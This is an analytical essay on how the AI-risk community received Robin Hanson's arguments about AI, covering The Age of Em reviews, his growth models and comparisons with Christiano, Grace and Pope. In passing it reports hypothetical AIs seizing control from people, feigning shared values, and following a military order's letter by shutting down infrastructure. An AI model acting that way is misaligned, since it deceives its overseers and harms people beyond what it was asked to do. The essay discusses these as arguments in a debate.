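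The collection of Hanson's posts that Panickssery made for LessWrong readers is more inclusive, with about 125 posts under five headings that run from how people think to what the future holds. The last group is about AI. One reader who welcomed the collection called Hanson an intellectual father of LessWrong and, much as Caplan had, remembered him as the first thinker who had seemed completely wrong and then turned out to be a big influence.

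These cases make it hard to believe that rationalists discount everything Hanson says. Nor did they adopt only the ideas that flattered them, since his account of signaling is as unflattering to rationalists as to anyone else. But the adopted ideas require less trust in his judgment than his views on AI do. An organization can try a prediction market and see how well it forecasts. A reader can use the Great Filter to think about why we see no alien civilizations without accepting any of Hanson's numbers. His advice to wait on AI risk is useful only to someone who believes his forecast. Because that forecast rests on judgments that are hard to check, a reputation for contrarian judgment could do more harm to the reception of his views on AI.

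A simpler difference is that few rationalists had a theory of why we see no signs of alien life before they read Hanson, but on AI they already had Yudkowsky's, and many had joined the community because of it. People usually accept a new idea more easily when they don't have to give up an existing one, whoever proposes it.

### *The Age of Em*

The 2016 book *The Age of Em* is a good test because it contains both kinds of idea. It applies economics and psychology to a strange future, which rationalists enjoyed, and assumes that the kind of AI they imagined will arrive late.

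Hanson assumes that building a mind from scratch is so hard that people will first learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. He calls these copies ems, short for emulations, and guesses that they will arrive within about a century. An em thinks and feels like the person it came from, but people can copy it, delete it, and run it faster or slower. An employer who needs a thousand programmers can make a thousand copies of one excellent programmer. Competition among copies pushes wages down to the cost of the hardware they run on.

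With labor so easy to make, the economy's growth depends mainly on how quickly it can make machines. Hanson estimated that today's factories take one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain, and he thought innovation could shorten this to weeks or days. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but those who own investments become very rich. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, but thousands of years in the experience of a fast em. Hanson doesn't try to predict what replaces it.

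He filled in this outline with findings from many fields. In a passage that Alexander quoted, Hanson reports that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores about 1 percent a minute, so workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks. He infers that many em tasks will last about an hour. Hanson put the chance of the exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of futures in which his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent of all futures.

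Alexander reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He said Hanson had influenced him more than almost any other writer, and he clearly enjoyed working out the consequences of the scenario. In one example, an em has saved $10, earns 1 percent interest, and would need $100 a year to run at full speed. The interest comes to 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of full speed forever. The em could therefore retire at once, though it would experience only one week every twenty years.

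Alexander's tone changed when he reached Hanson's treatment of AI. Hanson had compared a sudden intelligence explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot". Alexander was "a little bit offended" that Hanson would spend two pages of his book on the swear words of the future, yet dismiss only this idea as too weird. He wrote that he had "immense respect" for Hanson and hoped the offense would not bias his judgment, then explained why he thought the arguments were weak.

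Alexander accused Hanson of using two standards of evidence. On AI, Hanson had set aside surveys of researchers in favor of his own conversations with veterans, who said their fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. At 5 percent every twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years. But as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists how long brain emulation would take, and had based his estimate of a century on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

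Alexander also checked the source for Hanson's reply to the argument that more research funding should speed up progress. Hanson had said that extra funding usually brings much less than a proportional gain, but the paper he cited was about government spending on agricultural research and its effect on crop yields. Alexander knew of evidence that private research funding does much better.

Finally, he argued that engineers have usually built machines before understanding the biology that does the same job. Cars do not have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' airplane did not flap its wings. AI programs could already beat chess grandmasters, while researchers who had spent years trying to simulate a worm with very few neurons were still reluctant to say their simulation behaved like a worm.

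On the surface, this text fits the claim under test better than any other. Alexander, a leading rationalist, professes great respect for Hanson but thinks he is wrong about AI in particular, and even says his arguments seem "somewhat motivated". But Alexander supports this by showing where the two standards differ and what the cited paper is about, and a reader who had never heard of Hanson could check both. This is rejection on the merits. Alexander was also right about the order of events, since AI now does a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

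At the top of the review, Alexander disclosed that he had declined Hanson's offer to debate, mostly because he hates debating in real time and had poor computer equipment. Someone counting only debates would record this as a refusal to engage, although Alexander went on to write about 9,000 words.

Hanson was pleased with the review. In his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, he noted that Alexander accepted nearly everything the book said about what would happen if cheap ems came next. They disagreed on how likely that was and how good the resulting world would be, and Hanson claimed less expertise on both questions. This concession considerably weakens the book as evidence about AI risk, because the two sides disagree on whether ems or AI will come first.

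Alexander had predicted that employers would alter ems, with the equivalent of drugs or by controlling the brain's reward centers, until they wanted nothing except work. Hanson replied that breaks, wandering attention and love all help people to be productive, so competition would tend to repurpose these traits, not remove them. A commenter countered that the incentive to remove them would be strong, because an altered em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing power could take over its industry, and whoever had altered it could charge a fee on all of the industry's wages.

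Kokotajlo, who argued with Hanson about AI coalitions six years later, commented on Alexander's review that Hanson's scenario was "very incomplete", because after two years of ems somebody would build a superintelligent AI anyway. On this view, the scenario postpones the problem of AI risk and leaves it to the ems. Kokotajlo thought they would have more time to make the AI safe, since they think so fast, but they would also be competing fiercely, and some of them would have strange values. He called the prospect gloomy.

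Other reviewers with similar interests also admired the book without accepting its premise. The futurist Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Hanson's at the Future of Humanity Institute, predicted in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that it would become a classic, partly because it contained so much to disagree with. He thought Hanson had done too little to show that brain emulation was plausible. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), found the analysis valuable even if the scenario had much less than a 50 percent chance of happening. He noted that Hanson treats superintelligent software as unlikely but gives no advice about "modest probabilities of huge risks". This is a serious gap, because most people who worry about AI believe they face a risk of that kind.

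The harshest review came from Hanson's friend Caplan, who is not part of the AI risk community. He wrote on Econlib that the book "greatly displeases me" and that he would look elsewhere for an example of Hanson's greatness. In a later Econlib post (2016), he judged at least 90 percent of the details wrong, because he expected people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat the copies as slaves. He ranked the book at the 20th percentile of academic work for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of its forecasts. In the same passage, he called Hanson's journal article on futarchy "stupendous". Caplan had known Hanson's reputation for years, but it did not determine his opinion of either work.

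Caplan also saw a danger that Hanson had played down, that ems might turn on biological humans. Hanson hoped that ems would respect human property because seizing it would set a precedent that could threaten their own. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan answered that if ems are psychologically human, many of their generations will pass in one of ours, so even a small risk of violence in each adds up. At a thousand times human speed, for example, forty generations of 25 years pass in one calendar year. If each has a 1 percent chance of turning on humans, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 33 percent. Hanson later made much the same argument about AIs and human property, and Caplan's objection applies there too.

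In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that technology enthusiasts who found the book not weird enough were willing to say so, while people who found it too weird mostly kept quiet. He had heard privately of many who had planned to cover it until they fully realized what it was about. If he is right, some people did avoid the book to protect themselves, but they did so because of its subject. Rationalists and futurists, who did not fear the subject, gave it long reviews.

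A later survey suggests that few specialists now share the book's expectation about timing. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a negligible number of the experts surveyed thought digital minds were likely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The survey counted only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Participants' reasons included how close AGI seems and how far off whole brain emulation seems.

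### A grant to study gradual AI

Hanson's affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute gave him a place in the field but is weak evidence of how the field valued his work on AI. A grant he received in the month the book came out is better evidence, because the funder published its reasons. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* records an award of $277,435 over three years from June 2016. The total includes $12,910 added in July 2017, when the university raised what it charged to release him from teaching.

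Hanson proposed to work out the social consequences of human-level AI, assuming that it would come from the steady accumulation of software tools and that no single actor would control the process. He had described this future in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. The funder was therefore paying for a detailed account of the main alternative to foom from that alternative's best-known defender.

Open Philanthropy called him "a particularly original thinker" who knew economics, AI and futurism. It considered *The Age of Em* a thoughtful analysis, though it did not agree with all of it. Hanson already had an outline, and Open Philanthropy believed he would turn to other research without its funding, since nobody else seemed likely to provide the money. Its main worry was that his scenario might prove so unlikely that this could have been recognized in advance, for instance because advanced AI turned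 out to be very different from other software. It accepted that risk because it wanted to see many scenarios analyzed.

This grant is evidence against the claim that the field gave Hanson no attention. It came six years after his post on rape and two years after a Bloomberg columnist attacked him for that post. The grant does fit a milder claim, that people respected Hanson but doubted his conclusions. But the doubt in this case was about software, and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay to have it tested.

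The funder hoped the research would end in a book, but neither of the two books George Mason University lists for him is about that scenario. In April 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum, he was working on a book about grabby aliens. When he complained two months later that nobody engaged with him on AI risk, his critics still had only blog posts, interviews and the old debate to answer. A full book on gradual AI would have given them a better statement of his views to answer, and probably more reason to respond.

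### How later work uses his growth papers

Hanson wrote two papers on economic growth that bear directly on AI. The first, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), treats total world output over two million years as the sum of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate:

Y(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/τ₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/τ₂) + c₃ · 2^(t/τ₃) + …

Here c is the size of each component at the start and τ is the time it takes to double. A component that starts small but doubles quickly makes up little of the economy for a long time and then dominates it. Suppose one component starts a thousand times larger than another but doubles every 1,000 years, while the other doubles every 100. The faster-growing one catches up after about 1,100 years, and from then on the whole economy grows at roughly its rate. In Hanson's model, farming overtook hunting in this way, and industry then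 overtook farming.

Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, used the result near the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide public. He gave Hanson's doubling times for the economy as 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. Each transition thus made growth about 140 to 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Bostrom used the figures to persuade readers that much faster growth is not absurd, then went on to warn of dangers that Hanson thinks unlikely.

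David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, has studied the model most closely. In a summary for general readers, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he named Hanson's paper as one of two influences on his own work and credited Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a long period. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he called Hanson's model "sui generis", or one of a kind. He noted that its equation can be derived from a system whose components feed one another's growth, but that Hanson had not used this to justify it. The model also implies that everything behind the industrial revolution was already growing among our ape-like ancestors, but was too small to see.

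Roodman replaced the separate modes with one continuous law, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s · Y^B

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. He also added random shocks to represent events like plagues and wars. If growth keeps speeding up in this way, output becomes infinite at a finite date. His median estimate for that date was 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and might either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He did not believe that output would literally become infinite.

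He then tested the law by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing its predictions with what came next. It predicted the industrial revolution poorly. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the histories it generated from data up to 1700, and the next two data points, for 1870 and 1913, were also surprisingly high. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had probably broken with the past. This gives some support to Hanson's view that industry was a new mode rather than a continuation of the same curve, though it doesn't show that another mode is coming.

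A comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's review on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Hanson and nearly everyone else in the field for not systematically measuring how well their models fit the data. The commenter knew of one earlier paper, by the economist Michael Kremer, that had done this properly.

The second paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from the fact that a machine can help a worker or replace one. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes people more productive at the other jobs and raises their wages. As computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and wages can then fall.

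In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI described Hanson's model as earlier work that had put rough numbers on the effect of AI. In the model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, close to the rate at which computing capacity improves. The economy would then double about every two years instead of every sixteen. That is far slower than the doubling times of days or weeks he estimated from historical growth, or the months he predicted in 2023, and he presented the model as conservative. Erdil and Besiroglu discussed his work in one paragraph and then built their own models. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even.

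Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, took up the same question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and found it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He used Roodman's curve to present the historical evidence, and wrote in his summary of the report (2021) that it builds on Roodman's work, so Hanson's influence on this part of the argument was indirect. Davidson also cited a survey in which every economist thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. Hanson is therefore a dissenter among economists on growth, and researchers concerned with AI risk were among those who took his side most seriously.

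Hanson is cited less in the newest economics. The summary of growth models in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) names nine works, none of them Hanson's and none older than 2019. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that once people are no longer the bottleneck, growth will depend on accumulating computers and robots. Hanson modeled something close to this around 2001, but the paper instead cites works by Prettner and Growiec from 2019 onward. An economist might leave him out because of his reputation. It is at least as likely that his two old working papers have been replaced, as most research is, by newer models with better mathematics.

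| Work | What it uses | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Doubling times of past growth modes | Evidence for his own argument |
| Slate Star Codex | The case that ems will come before AI | Position argued against |
| Roodman | The growth-mode model | An influence, then a model to improve on |
| Davidson | The long history of growth, through Roodman | Indirect |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | The estimate of 40 percent growth | Earlier result, summarized |
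| *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* | Nothing in its summary of growth models | Absent |

Citation totals are less useful than these individual cases. An author's note at the bookseller Porchlight Books, written after *The Age of Em* came out, credits Hanson with over 3,100 citations, and his university's page gave 6,958 in August 2026. So he has received more citations since the book than in his whole career before it. But in June 2026 the website Rankless counted only about 2,100, for 61 papers, and in January the economics index IDEAS listed only one work citing *The Age of Em*, a 2024 article on prediction markets. The counts differ because each index covers different publications. None of these totals separates his work on AI from the rest.

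Roodman named Hanson as an influence two years after the articles about sexual inequality, and Erdil and Besiroglu described his model three years after the cancelled talk in Munich. His reputation evidently didn't stop people who worked on AI from citing him. The citations show that these researchers knew his work, but not that they believed it. They used what he says about how much AI could change the economy, where he and the AI risk community largely agree, and could do so without accepting his case against foom. Davidson wrote that estimating when transformative AI will arrive helps Open Philanthropy decide how much priority to give various causes, including the risks of advanced AI. Hanson's history of growth thus became part of the background to decisions about spending, although he thinks the money should mostly be saved for later.

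## Similar doubts from people without his reputation

If Hanson's reputation keeps people from taking his doubts about AI seriously, similar doubts should fare better when they come from someone else. Three people raised such doubts in the community within a year of his June 2022 complaint, and none was known for unpopular theories about medicine, charity or sex. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher Kokotajlo had told Hanson to read, disputed Yudkowsky's account of a sudden takeover. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Hanson in 2019, listed gaps in the general case for AI risk. Quintin Pope, who studies how people and AI systems come to have values, disputed what Yudkowsky had said on a podcast.

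### Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky

Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* on June 19, 2022, four days before Hanson's Overcoming Bias post. He was answering the same list of dangers that Kokotajlo quoted to Hanson a few days later. He listed nineteen points of agreement with Yudkowsky, then a longer list of disagreements.

Several of the disagreements resemble arguments Hanson had made since 2008. Christiano expected AI systems to improve AI by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually, with no crucial threshold between systems that can improve themselves and systems that can't. He thought that before any AI could overpower humanity with molecular machines, other AIs would already have either transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways". He also faulted Yudkowsky for having expected real AI to come from a small group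 rather than a large industry.

But Christiano did not find gradual progress reassuring. He thought AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable, and might take only months. He also thought there was a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. Hanson relies on owners to notice faults and fix them. Christiano agreed that people usually solve technical problems this way, but he expected companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. Hanson's taxi firm would notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars, but on Christiano's view it should worry about an AI that is misaligned and still sends them.

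Christiano had also given a reason to work on the problem early that does not depend on foom. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that thorough preparation might cut this to 5 percent. Because so few people worked on it, he thought one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that improvement:

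0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one part in 20,000.

Christiano considered this a good tradeoff, given how much is at stake. The calculation shows why a gradualist might find the work worthwhile, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, who had told AI Impacts that most of it should wait. To answer that objection, Christiano also needs his claim that there may be little time between the first clear warning and the loss of control.

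One reader of Christiano's earlier debates with Yudkowsky was confused about why their disagreement mattered, since both men thought alignment was hard and the danger serious, and they seemed to differ mostly about what the world would look like shortly before the end. The stakes of Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky are clearer, because they disagree about whether most work on alignment should be happening at all.

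Readers received Christiano's post warmly. One called it fantastic, and another agreed with almost all of it. In the comments, Christiano put the chance of losing control to AI at about 20 percent. This relieved a reader who had expected a figure between 30 and 90 percent.

A researcher then mentioned a similar list of disagreements they had written privately. Yudkowsky asked why it had stayed private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree openly until Christiano did. One reader answered that when a leader of the community writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone's ideas are, most people conclude they should keep quiet, except perhaps established figures like Christiano. Another wrote that people who disagree with Yudkowsky have to meet a much higher standard before anyone listens. A third guessed that most people had ordinary reasons for not publishing, and thought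 LessWrong was good at showing that it valued strong criticism.

These comments are evidence that a critic's standing matters in this community. In 2019 Hanson had similarly complained that people in the field chose which critics to answer by status. But the readers were describing a penalty for being unknown or for contradicting Yudkowsky, not for having a contrarian reputation.

### Grace's list of gaps

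In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace (2022) summarized the usual argument in three steps and looked for gaps in each. The steps are that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future.

The first step requires AIs that consistently do whatever best serves a goal. Such an AI has a reason to control anything that could help, and therefore to take control from people. But Grace pointed out that a machine can tend to produce a result without taking every opportunity to do so. A thermostat does this, and so might a much cleverer system that tidies a house or runs a company's social media. If strict maximizers are as dangerous as people fear, customers should want something less single-minded, just as employers often prefer workers who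 follow the rules to workers who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

On the second step, Grace observed that people already differ in what they value, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for you, on average, than a future run by other people. She also doubted that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one part, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin everything. Grace replied that a drawing of a face with no nose also looks wrong, but programs that learn from photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. This is a good answer to the worry that programmers will forget something, but it doesn't rule out an AI that learns what people want and only pretends to want it too, a possibility Grace acknowledged.

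Two of Grace's points are very close to Hanson's. He also says that people who fear AIs for their values forget how much human values differ, and he compares AI to large organizations. Grace wrote that corporations pursue goals that don't match ours and can do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet people keep them more or less under control. Hanson recommended the essay on Twitter that December. Unlike Hanson, she did not argue from the history of economic growth or advise people to wait. She described *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* as a list of gaps she saw in the argument, and added that other writers might already have filled some of them.

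Five days after Grace's essay appeared, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to it point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that existing work had already answered some of her objections and that stating the case for risk slightly differently removed the rest. One reader still found Grace persuasive on whether an AI would do better to work within the system than to seize power. Jenner and Treutlein had answered that some sufficiently capable AI could take over the world as it was in 2022. The reader argued, much as Hanson does, that the world would change, because people would get better at controlling AIs and could use some AIs to keep others in check.

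In *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, another reader considered all three steps likely but went through her objections one by one to see whether any should change their mind. Shapira read Hanson in a similar way a few months later, and began *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* by saying that Hanson's arguments had not reduced his high level of worry.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* had never heard the comparison with corporations and called it "terrific". Another thought it was the weakest argument in the essay, because employees' interests often conflict and employees can stop a company from doing anything too objectionable. This reader added that large corporate conspiracies tend to leak, while an AI has no trouble coordinating with itself. A LessWrong reader made nearly the same objection to Hanson in 2023. Since the objection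 came up with both Grace and Hanson, these readers were probably judging the comparison rather than the person making it.

### Pope's reply to the Bankless interview

Pope and Hanson both answered Yudkowsky's Bankless interview, Hanson as a guest on the same podcast and Pope in a long post on LessWrong. Pope began by crediting Hanson with the observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language. Skeptics seldom bother to learn it, Pope wrote, so they attack the general plausibility of the belief rather than the insiders' specific arguments. Pope described himself as an alignment insider, put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, and went through the interview claim by claim.

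Pope agreed with Hanson that progress would probably be smooth, though he expected it to be fast. Yudkowsky had cited Go, in which programs went from matching professionals to beating the world champion within about a year. Pope replied that skill at a single task often jumps, but competence across many tasks improves much more evenly, and general intelligence covers a very wide range of tasks. Hanson expects jumps to average out for the same reason, but his evidence comes from citations and locomotives, while Pope used measurements of how neural networks improve as they grow.

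Pope also doubted that self-improvement would suddenly transform the field. He listed eleven methods that researchers had already tried, including networks that edit their own connections and language models that rewrite their own training data. Most had not worked very well, and he thought the useful ones were compatible with existing methods for controlling AI.

Like Hanson, Pope expected AIs to resemble us more than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky pictures the possible minds as a huge sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny part of it. Pope argued that the minds people can build soon also occupy a small part of that sphere, because developers use similar learning methods on similar data, most of it human writing. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, although the network had nearly 30 million. He took this as a sign that similar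 training leaves little room for variation, though that doesn't show that the resulting minds will be kind.

Pope did not share Hanson's reliance on economics or his view that most of the work should wait. Pope's 5 percent estimate is also much higher than Hanson's estimate of well below 1 percent for foom, although the two numbers cover different events.

Many readers thanked Pope, and one summarized the whole post in fifteen numbered points to check their understanding. Yudkowsky only corrected Pope's reading of one remark and offered to respond to a single point of Pope's choice. A reader protested that people in the field often accuse critics of not engaging with their ideas, and that Pope had done the work of engaging. Another replied that Yudkowsky had engaged extensively with critics over the years and did not owe everyone a full answer. So Pope, who wrote on LessWrong, used its vocabulary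 and had no reputation for scandal, also failed to get the kind of debate Hanson had in 2008.

### Votes and comments

Readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum vote posts up or down, which gives each post a score called karma. The table compares the karma of Christiano's and Pope's posts with that of other people's posts linking to Hanson's work. For Grace, the published replies are a better guide than karma.

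| Work | Where readers voted | Karma | Comments | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, June 2022 | Original post, Alignment Forum | 917 | — | March 15, 2026 |
| Pope, 2023 | Author's copy, Effective Altruism Forum | 166 | 21 | December 2026 |
| Hanson, June 2022 | Two links, LessWrong | 22 (second link) | 14 (first link) | December 2026 |
| Hanson, April 2023 | Link, Effective Altruism Forum | 41 | 3 | December 2026 |

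Christiano's score, from Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano's AI Alignment Research*, is about 42 times that of the second link to Hanson's 2022 post. The comparison is very unfair to Hanson. Readers vote less for links than for original posts, because the poster has written almost nothing and anyone who likes the piece can say so on the author's own site. The second link was also a duplicate whose top line sent readers to the first *Linkpost*. Christiano had a large following on the forum, and he was answering a post by Yudkowsky that the forum was already discussing.

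Pope's copy and the link to Hanson's Quillette essay are a better comparison, since both appeared on the same site in 2023. Pope's score is about four times as high, but scores vary nearly that much for a single author. Longterm Wiki's copy of Christiano's profile lists a December 2022 post, on how alignment differs from its near-term uses, with a score of 255. His reply to Yudkowsky scored 3.6 times as high, and his reputation is unlikely to have changed much in the six months between them.

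Karma also combines approval with interest, since readers may vote for a post because they think it is right, because they find it useful though wrong, or because they want more people to see it. A community that mostly fears AI will tend to give lower scores to someone who tells it not to worry, even if every voter reads the argument fairly.

Comment counts don't measure engagement any better. More than half of the 21 comments on Pope's copy are about ice cream, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of a food with more sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate. A reader pointed out that honey poured over animal fat has more sugar and fat than ice cream, and a reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, conceded the point.

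Unlike the dozen comments about dessert that Pope got, one of the three comments under the link to Hanson's essay is a serious objection. The commenter thought Hanson treated AIs either as tools that people control or as beings with interests and rights of their own, and feared something in between. In the commenter's scenario, a government in a crisis might order an AI to weaken an enemy's ability to attack. The AI could shut down power plants, dams and air traffic control within hours, following the letter of the order but not its spirit, and the enemy could reply in kind. Millions might die without foom or an AI rebellion.

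### Differences other than reputation

Christiano, Grace and Pope used the field's terms and published on the forums where the community argues, while Hanson published on his own blog and in a magazine and left others to post links. Christiano and Pope also answered claims that Yudkowsky had made within the previous few months. Hanson's 2022 post dealt with the newer arguments much more briefly, and his *Linkpost* readers in 2023 complained that he had left out the usual reasons for not waiting. Any of these differences could have reduced the attention he received, even if he had never written about medicine or sex.

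Christiano also agrees with the community that the risk is grave. The first of his nineteen points of agreement with Yudkowsky was that powerful AI has a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". Readers could accept everything he wrote about gradual progress and carry on with their work, but many who accepted Hanson's argument would have to conclude that they should work on something else.

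Agreement about the risk can't be the whole explanation, because Grace questioned every step of the case for it and still got a good hearing. Comparing her with Hanson is the most informative of the three tests. Both admitted they hadn't read much of the relevant literature. Grace wrote that she hoped to read other people's arguments at some point, "but this is not that day". Jenner and Treutlein told her that some of her points already had answers, and gave her those answers. Kokotajlo told Hanson to go and read, and said he did not feel motivated to engage.

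A reader's impatience with Hanson might have played a part here. But Kokotajlo's stated reason was that Hanson had not addressed the arguments for risk and Grace had, though he then argued with Hanson at length anyway. Grace stated the case in a form its supporters recognized and said which steps she doubted. She also worked in the field and presented her objections as questions that someone might answer, while Hanson wrote as someone explaining once again why he had not changed his mind.

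Readers valued Christiano's disagreements highly, even though he warned that he had stated them "mostly without argument". Hanson gave arguments and still moved few people. One good reason to trust Christiano more is his long experience in alignment research. Another is that he had just agreed with Yudkowsky on nineteen points, which made him look like a critic who objects selectively, and such a critic's objections are more informative. Hanson's reputation may have made him look like someone who objects out of habit, although he and Christiano were making some of the same objections.
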